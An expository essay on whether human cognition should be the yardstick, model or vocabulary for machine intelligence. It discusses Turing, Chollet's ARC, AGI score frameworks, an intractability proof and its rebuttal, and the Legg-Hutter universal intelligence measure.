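# Can human cognition be the only guide to understanding machine intelligence?

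## What it means to use human cognition as a guide to machines

Human cognition is the set of processes by which people perceive, remember, reason and use language. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) constantly borrow from the study of human cognition. They give AI systems university exams, describe them as "reasoning" or "remembering", and tend to expect that a system that can solve a hard problem can also solve an easy one. Some borrowing is probably unavoidable, because psychologists have studied people for far longer than anyone has studied machines. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much it can help people understand AI systems. Whether engineers should build these systems to resemble people is a separate question.

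A test that indicates broader ability in humans may not do so in machines. In a digit span test, psychologists read a child a string of digits to repeat, lengthening the string until the child fails. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) noted that children with a long digit span tend to do well on other mental tasks too, and suggested that the span may reflect how much a child can hold and work on at once. He added that the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. A pocket calculator, for example, can hold as many digits as its display has room for, but can only do arithmetic with them. Its score would accurately measure how many digits it retains, but would not indicate the other abilities that tend to accompany a long digit span in children.

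### Four uses of the comparison

"Human reference point" here means human cognition used as the standard, the model or the source of concepts for describing a machine. People use this reference point in at least four ways.

One way to use human cognition is as a yardstick for how good a system is. Early definitions of artificial intelligence did this. McCarthy described the goal as making machines behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, described it as making them do things that would require intelligence in people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives both definitions as standard. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems) still report a human score beside the machines' scores.

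Human cognition can also serve as a model of mechanism, a guess at how the system works inside. In a survey of brain-inspired computing, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe several recent innovations in AI as mirroring brain processes such as working memory and memory consolidation. How much this tells us about mechanism depends on what "mirroring" means, since two systems can do similar jobs by quite different steps.

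People also use human cognition to predict what a machine can do. A person who can work through difficult mathematics can also count the cups on a table, but it can be a mistake to expect the same of a machine. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that general-purpose models excel in complex contexts yet fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Researchers say a system has a jagged profile when it does well at tasks people find hard but badly at ones they find easy. Specific failures become outdated quickly as newer models arrive, so this example matters less than the broader point that a machine's success at hard tasks may not carry over to easy ones.

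Finally, human psychology supplies a vocabulary for describing machines. Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make AI systems seem more human-like than they are, and that the risk grows as the systems get better at mimicking human language. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. They grant that the assumptions behind such terms are often useful, but worry that the terms narrow what researchers think of trying.

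A limit on one of these uses does not necessarily limit the others, as chess programs show. By the time McCarthy wrote, they played at grandmaster level, and games against grandmasters were a good way to establish that. But grandmasters were a poor guide to how the programs worked. People divide a position into parts, analyse the parts and then consider how they interact. The programs of that time analysed the position as a whole and compensated with more computation, many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue. A commentator could still say that the program "threatened" a bishop, and the audience would know which move to expect.

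So an argument that machines work differently from people does not by itself show that people are a bad yardstick, or that a psychological verb is misleading. It may weaken the other uses of human cognition as a guide, such as predicting what a machine will do. A teacher who watches a pupil carry correctly in one sum expects correct carrying in the next, because she has an idea of the procedure the pupil follows. If a machine follows a different procedure, she needs another reason to expect the same of it. But anyone who claims that the difference undermines these uses has to argue it case by case.

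### From the imitation game to useful machines

People used humans as the standard for judging machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that the interrogator cannot judge by looks or voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

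In one of Turing's sample exchanges for the imitation game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the respondent answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not comment on the error, but it fits his assumption that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. A machine playing the game therefore has to hide what it does well. Turing saw that this was unfair, and pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well. That answer makes success good evidence of intelligence but leaves failure nearly uninformative.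 McCarthy later read the test as one-sided in this way, because a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one.

Turing's proposal was about behaviour. A quarter of a century later, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a bolder claim about mechanism in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means that the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out.

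If that is right, minds and suitable computers belong to one kind, and studying either gives evidence about the other. Newell and Simon worked on that basis. They recorded people thinking aloud while solving problems, took from the transcripts many of the basic mechanisms for their General Problem Solver, an early program for problems of many sorts, and used programs in turn as theories of what the human subjects were doing. They insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. Part of their evidence for it was that nobody had offered a specific competing account of intelligent action; the rivals they discussed were behaviourism and Gestalt theory, two older schools of psychology. That evidence is weaker now, because neural networks, which store what they learn in the strengths of connections between simple units rather than in explicit symbols, have since provided such an account.

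Other researchers cared less about minds than about machines that solve problems. Asked whether AI is about simulating human intelligence, McCarthy answered "sometimes but not always or even usually". He described two lines of research, one that studies people and imitates their psychology or physiology, and one that studies the problems the world poses to any intelligence, using whatever methods work. He thought both should eventually succeed. He still judged success by comparison with people, which is consistent with leaving the choice of mechanism open. He said that the ultimate aim was to match people at solving problems and achieving goals, and that there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence independent of people, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should count as intelligent. He also used the comparison to identify gaps in understanding. He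 argued that wherever people beat computers, or computers need vast computation to keep up, the designers have failed to understand some mechanism that the task requires.

### What a language model is

Much of this argument concerns language models. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Developers obtain this function by training a neural network on a very large body of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the text. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. People also use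 "language model" for the larger systems, such as chatbots, that developers build around the function.

Developers usually then train the network to follow instructions and solve problems. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an additional stage for so-called reasoning models, in which the network is trained on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on formal problems with checkable answers. These models generate "thinking" tokens before they answer, and developers can control how many they may generate.

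*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that training a network to predict the next token leaves open how the network does it. To predict well, models learn, for instance, whether a word is serving as a noun or a verb, and which earlier word a pronoun refers to. A predictor could in principle use meaning. A critic who wants the most deflating description also has no obvious reason to stop at prediction, and could just as well call the system a number cruncher. Shanahan, whose earlier paper many readers took as a statement of the deflating view, later wrote that he should have said "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. Describing how a model is trained is a useful corrective to loose talk, but it cannot settle what has formed inside the network. People wrote most of the training text, which is a reason to expect human-like output but a much weaker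 reason to expect a human-like process behind it.

### What stands behind a score

Because a system's output doesn't always reflect the process behind it, researchers need the distinction cognitive scientists draw between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf define both without assuming a human mind: performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets the standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly. Similarly, a reasoning model can fail a problem when limited to a few thinking tokens but solve it when allowed more, so testing it only under the tighter limit would underestimate its competence.

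Psychologists also use the term "construct" for an unobserved trait that a test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning ability or extraversion. Researchers infer extraversion from answers to a questionnaire, relying on considerable evidence about how such answers relate to behaviour. The construct for the digit-span test is roughly the amount of information a child can work with at one time. The same score from the calculator reflects the size of a storage register and doesn't measure that construct.

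Saying that a machine does something "the way people do" is also ambiguous because it can refer to any of three levels of analysis, which the vision scientist David Marr distinguished. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, restate them for AI researchers: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedure it uses, and the physical parts or software that run the procedure. Marr's own example was a supermarket cash register. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of how shopping works: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, and returning an item cancels its price. The register may store numbers as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry, and its physical parts may be gears or circuits. A child with pencil and paper may follow the same procedure using a brain, while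 a second register that calculates in binary would get the same answers by a different procedure. *Theory Before the Test*, a paper on theory-building in psychology, illustrates the levels with the task of sorting a list of numbers, which can be done by one person, a computer program or a group of people.

The levels help show what a criticism is about. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss the complaint that a program which learned to play Atari games does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. The critic may mean that the program had the wrong goal, since its designers asked it to maximise the score, not to discover objects. Or the critic may mean that its type of neural network is badly suited to representing separate objects. These complaints call for different replies. The levels also make the old dispute over symbols look less stark, because a route-planning program can carry out a symbolic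 search guided by rules of thumb from a neural network.

Millière and Rathkopf use the same distinction to warn against including physical facts about brains in the definition of a competence. Such a definition rules out computers from the start, so no experiment could bear on whether they have the competence.

### Two opposite biases

Anthropomorphism is crediting a machine with human qualities without sufficient evidence. Ibrahim and Cheng describe it as an automatic response that even people with technical expertise show. Anthropocentric bias is judging a machine by human standards without reason to think they apply, and refusing to consider that a competence might be real yet unlike ours. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two forms of this bias, one about a machine's failures and the other about its unfamiliar methods. They think researchers guard against anthropomorphism far better.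 Critics readily ask whether a successful model has merely found a shortcut, but seldom ask whether something incidental made a model fail, although psychologists routinely ask this about human subjects. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these critics want to dampen exaggerated claims, which they consider a respectable motive but not an excuse. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote of comparative psychology that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

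Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric bias distort verdicts in opposite directions, but the same habit can contribute to both. Ibrahim and Cheng list the use of benchmarks originally meant for people among the field's anthropomorphic assumptions. Using such a benchmark without justification looks more like anthropocentric bias under Millière and Rathkopf's definitions. Both descriptions can be fair, because a researcher who takes the result at face value will overrate a model that passes for reasons no human candidate would have, and underrate one that fails for such reasons.

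Few authors defend human cognition as the only guide in all four uses. Turing allowed for thinking unlike a person's, and even Newell and Simon, who linked minds and machines most closely, said that their notion of a symbol was not restricted to human symbol systems. The strongest defence concerns measurement. François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, argues that a test of general intelligence has to take human abilities as its reference. Millière and Rathkopf consider a related argument that human cognition is the only appropriate yardstick for language models, because people are the only indisputable example of cognition driven by language and the models get their abilities from data that people produced. They concede that research presumably has to begin with this comparison, but they want human abilities to serve as a first template, not as conditions that anything must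 meet to count as cognitive. They expect that the research may end in a set of concepts fitted to machines. Their reply seems right on this point, because the lack of other clear examples is a better reason to start from people than to measure only against them.

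## The case for measuring machines against people

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) accepts that forms of intelligence very unlike the human one could exist and be valuable, but he concludes that researchers still have to measure machines against people. He starts by rejecting a bad argument for a similar conclusion.

The bad argument for measuring machines against people treats human skills as a checklist for machines, and chess was once near the top. In 1973 Allen Newell observed that chess players search, plan, evaluate and learn in several ways, and researchers assumed that a champion program would have to do the same. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they realised that they had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought. Chollet argues that only people need those general abilities to become good at chess. Nobody is born knowing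 how to play, so someone who plays well must have used a general ability to learn the game, and would probably learn other things well too.

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill like this by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. With unlimited data, the program needs hardly any intelligence. It could use a table that lists an enormous number of situations in a video game, each with a good move, and copy the move from the entry most similar to the current situation. With enough entries, it would play as well as anyone could want but be useless for everything else. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were a lot like this table. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat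 it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some scope of tasks. Measuring it must account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

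### Why the scope has to be human

Most of the case for a human reference point rests on the phrase "some scope of tasks". Chollet first argues that the scope must be specified. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no method for solving optimisation problems does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, including those with no useful pattern. A method can only be good for some problems at the expense of others. This doesn't settle much by itself, because the problems that come up in our universe are an orderly selection from the possible ones. Human intelligence could still be good at every problem that could come up in practice.

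Chollet thinks human intelligence isn't universal. When people look for the shortest route through a few dots on a page, their answers are close to the best possible. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest dot. Finding a short route resembles navigation, which human brains evolved to do. People are also good at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and almost unable to solve them in four. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. He expects people who run well to also tend to swim and throw well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but that doesn't mean a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus.

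If human intelligence is specialised in this way, researchers can't treat it as a sample of some universal intelligence, so they have to choose a scope of tasks to measure. Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He adds that people wouldn't recognise intelligence in a system whose scope didn't overlap with theirs, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope anyone can meaningfully assess at present. He concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." He is arguing partly against Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed measuring all intelligence on a single absolute scale.

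The argument for limiting the scope of tasks is stronger than the argument for limiting it to human-relevant ones. The latter limit is a practical necessity that would end if someone found a good way to assess other tasks. "Human-relevant" could also mean either tasks people can do or tasks people want done. Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the problems that human minds handle badly, but plenty of people want such numbers multiplied. His argument is a good reason to choose tasks based on human interests, but a weaker reason to make human performance the standard for all of them, because multiplication is better judged by whether the answer is right.

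### What Chollet built into ARC

Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), puts the argument into practice. Each task is a puzzle about grids, and the solver has to find a rule that also works for new grids. Chollet wants people and machines to start from the same knowledge so that the comparison between them is fair. This requires a list of what people know before they learn anything, which he takes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology.

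According to this theory, people innately assume that the world contains objects, which hold together, persist and affect one another only by contact. They expect some of those objects to be agents that pursue goals. They can add and compare small numbers, and they have a sense of distance, of direction and of one thing being inside another. Chollet wants test tasks to rely on these assumptions and on no acquired knowledge. That excludes words and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. He admits that psychologists have not settled the exact list, and says the test should change as they learn more.

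ARC uses human cognition both to define the scope of the test and to decide what knowledge a test-taker should start with. Chollet says that nobody should use such a test to compare people with a system that has more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and that a system with less will be at a disadvantage. If a developer trains a system on thousands of similar puzzles, the system gains skill in the way he warned about, and a high score is then weaker evidence that it learns efficiently.

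The set-up can matter a great deal even for closely related systems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 18% in its Pro version and about 10% in the version labelled High. "GPT-5's ARC score" is therefore an incomplete description of a result. These 2025 figures don't show what newer models can do.

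### Human abilities as a checklist

Chollet deliberately leaves psychologists' detailed lists of human cognitive abilities out of his tests, because he thinks they are too contested, and perhaps too centred on people, to serve as a strict template for machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term researchers have used loosely for decades, as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

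The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, that is evidence for a broad memory ability behind all of them. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

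Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the theory and give each 10% of a total score, so 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
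| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total of 57% combines very uneven scores. It has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story later on or keeping to a correction without another reminder. A new employee with this profile would write excellent reports but arrive each morning with no memory of the day before. Despite its total, GPT-5 is therefore unlike a person a little over halfway to the abilities of a well-educated adult. The 30-point gain between the models is also uneven, since three of the ten abilities, including both kinds of long-term memory, did not improve.

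Chollet argues that a test of general ability should exclude reading, writing and other abilities that people acquire through experience, because enough training data can produce them in a machine. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together account for 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. By his standard, then, much of each total reflects what the models absorbed in training. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a well-educated adult is by definition someone who has absorbed a lot, and that they set out to measure how much a system can do. Both sides want a human reference point, but they disagree about which human to use and whether to measure a person's ability to learn or what the person has learned.

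Fourati's complaint is about the averaging. Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for total failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that depend on a number p:

AGI(p) = (the average of each score raised to the power p), raised to the power 1/p

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise imbalance more heavily. When p is 0, it is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A system with scores of 100 and 0 on two abilities has an ordinary average of 50 and a geometric mean of 0. Fourati averages the results for values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average, one point above the published one) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

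The zeros should count for more than they do in a simple average, but the 24% isn't obviously a better number. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive value to keep the formula usable, and some of the intermediate results depend on that value. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be 0% with the real zero left in. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because percentages on two different tests have no common unit.

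The penalty for imbalance is also based on human psychology. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that extreme imbalance in people is associated with impairment. Whether the same is true of a machine depends on how the machine works. If a model can write notes to a file and read them the next day, poor memory might limit it much less than it would limit a person. For some purposes, it is best to report these results as a table of separate scores with no total.

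### A profile in place of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing machines with people on ten cognitive faculties instead of using a single score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the universal measure that Chollet rejected, which suggests that a person can want an absolute scale in theory and still find a human one useful in practice.

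Evaluation has three stages. Researchers first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, preferably tasks that its developers have never seen and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, including the same instructions and access to tools. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. Finally, researchers calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 620 people out of 1,000 on reasoning tasks would be at the 62nd percentile for reasoning.

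Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real-world contexts. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from that. Separate scores are more informative than a total because a zero for memory storage would remain visible. Percentiles also show that "human level" is a range, because they reflect how much real people differ, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with one idealised adult.

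The paper's most important concession is about its list of faculties. Burnell and colleagues say it is possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. They also expect to find cognitive processes in these systems that people do not have. They present the framework as a starting point. They say it measures what a system can accomplish and leaves open how the system does it, and they refer readers to Marr for this distinction.

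The concession limits what a profile can show, though it doesn't undermine the framework. If a system has a process that people lack, the process will appear in its profile only through its effect on the ten human faculties. A percentile also stops being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample, because a system slightly better than the best person gets the same result as one that is vastly better.

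Burnell and colleagues also want researchers to test whole systems, including built-in tools, since that is what people use. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. With this approach, the note-taking file from the earlier example would count toward the system's memory.

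For now the framework is mostly a plan, and the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. In the accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to build tests for five of the framework's ten abilities, those with the largest gaps in evaluation: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They described cognitive science as "one important piece of the puzzle", a more modest claim than Chollet's "necessary".

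### Does human text make a human-like machine?

None of this depends on machines resembling people. Chollet's argument would apply just as well to a system found on another planet. But language models are more closely connected to people, because they learn from human writing. A model trained to predict human text improves by getting better at predicting what a person would write next, so it seems reasonable to expect a very good one to behave like a person. If so, human cognition would be the natural guide to language models, whether or not it is for machines in general.

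The argument has some force when applied to a model's output. It is weaker for reasoning models, because their further training rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Text is also only a partial record of human behaviour, since it usually leaves out the writer's situation and the thinking that came before the words.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a far stronger objection. They claim to have proved that building a human-like system by learning from human data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable, roughly, if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could solve any but the smallest cases. If they are right, any system that engineers produce in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which looks human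 in casual tests and differs from people in an enormous number of situations.

Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with things people might do in them. The examples contain no errors. Each situation s is a string of up to n zeros and ones, and some set of behaviours B(s), out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like in that situation. She has to find a program A, below a certain size, that satisfies

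Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer. Suppose there are two possible behaviours and one is human-like. With a margin of 1/n and situations of 100 digits, the program needs to choose the human-like one 51% of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

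Van Rooij and colleagues then show that an efficient method for this task would also solve a problem that an earlier result had shown to be intractable. In that problem, someone supplies example inputs, each paired with a zero or a one, and promises that either a small, efficient program predicts the digit perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. One could run Dr. Ingenia's method on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, the first case holds. If repeated attempts all fail to do so, the second almost certainly does. Since nobody can solve the problem efficiently, they argue, no such method can exist.

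### The reply to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is the distribution supplied by the coin-toss problem, which can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail completely on these other distributions. It would then be no help with the coin-toss problem, and the contradiction would disappear.

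Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with another task, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof uses no fact about people, so it would also "prove" that learning this task is intractable, when in fact it is easy. He makes the same point with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify years ago.

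The proof shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already accepted. Learning methods succeed because they favour certain patterns and the data contain those patterns. Human behaviour is full of structure. A record of people playing chess, for instance, consists almost entirely of legal moves. Someone would have to show that no efficient method can learn this kind of structure, and the proof doesn't attempt to.

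A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, because people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the person's written working, the learning problem may become much easier, and that if the data leave out a secret key, the problem is hopeless but uninteresting. The second point seems right, since other people can't predict the output of a secret code either, and nobody thinks that makes them less human.

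In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) repeats the criticism and adds an argument from nature, which is that a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who believes that no physical process could do this with feasible resources must either attribute it to astonishing luck or doubt one of the most widely held assumptions in computer science. This argument is less persuasive than the original reply. Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, and a single success does not show how the resources required grow with the size of the problem, which is what determines whether it is intractable.

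Both replies come from the same critic, so the second isn't independent support for the first, but readers can check the central point themselves. The formal statement of Dr. Ingenia's problem gives her "a way of sampling from a distribution", and doesn't require this distribution to be related to people. The proof therefore fails to establish the claim in the paper's abstract. Guerzhoy says that he hasn't proved the opposite, and that human behaviour might still be too hard to learn. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. Their observation that AI systems often look less human under stricter testing depends on the results of those tests, not on the proof.

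The argument from human text therefore survives this objection, but it doesn't support a theory of how language models work. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that many algorithms could differ from human cognition and still produce sufficiently human-like behaviour. Even if a system learned everything it could from human data, we wouldn't know which of these algorithms it had learned. Chollet's argument doesn't settle this, because it is about which tasks to measure, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave the question open. These arguments are good reasons to measure machines against people on abilities that people care about. But a model could match an educated adult on every faculty in the DeepMind framework using steps that no person has ever taken, and its profile wouldn't show the difference.

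## Defining intelligence without reference to people

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence for anything that acts, including people, twenty years before Legg helped write the DeepMind framework. They argue that ordinary intelligence tests work well for people but are clearly unsuitable for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. Psychologists write separate tests for children and adults, but separate tests don't help compare subjects that differ completely in senses, speed and surroundings.

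Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what the definitions had in common, and condensed it into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is whatever acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on, which could be a whole world or a game of tic-tac-toe. They then turned this sentence into a formula that doesn't refer to people.

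### The formula, term by term

At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because rewards can convey a goal without language, as when a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. The environment determines what earns a reward. A chess environment, for example, rewards winning.

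The intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the odds of each observation and reward. This includes environments with coin tosses, because a program can give the odds of heads without predicting the toss.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.

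K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, citing Occam's razor. An intelligence test that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 and marks 10 as correct also rewards a preference for simple explanations. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, but then gives 58.

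Suppose there were only two environments. Environment A has a complexity of 2 bits and environment B has 4, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.0625. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and agent 2 earns the reverse.

Agent 1: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 ≈ 0.231

Agent 2: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.0625 × 0.9 ≈ 0.081

Agent 1 scores higher because it is good at the simpler environment. For a similar reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low. Chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward should beat one that acts at random, because almost every environment has some regularity that the table can capture. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score, but nobody can build it because no program can compute its choices.

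### Simple for which machine?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language comes from a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If a different reference machine makes B the 2-bit environment and A the 4-bit one, agent 1 scores 0.081 and agent 2 scores 0.231. This reverses their ranking, although neither agent has changed.

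Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that changing the reference machine changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one machine will run on the other with a translator attached. But in the toy example, a limit of two bits still allows the ranking to reverse. If the translator is 100 bits long, weights can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

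Nine years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice can matter in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". One of their examples gives 99.9% of the total weight to a single environment, in which one of the two possible first actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward forever. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. This version of the measure is legitimate because every computable environment still has some weight.

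Leike and Hutter use a more elaborate version of this trick to prove that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They also prove that AIXI, the best possible agent under one choice of weights, can score almost zero under another that gives other agents nearly the maximum.

Leike and Hutter agree that their reference machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test that researchers could use to choose a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted one, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

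Requiring short translators may not exclude many machines anyway. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow any chosen policy as long as it expects that policy to earn at least some threshold reward. With a threshold of one thousandth of the maximum reward, this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction grows with the length of the policy's description, so a policy as simple as "do nothing" adds little to its length.

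Even given this result, some reference machines may be more sensible than others. The result also doesn't strictly refute Legg and Hutter's expectation that simple machines would give very capable agents roughly similar scores, but they didn't prove it. Until someone supports that expectation, the formula defines a family of measures whose scores can differ completely.

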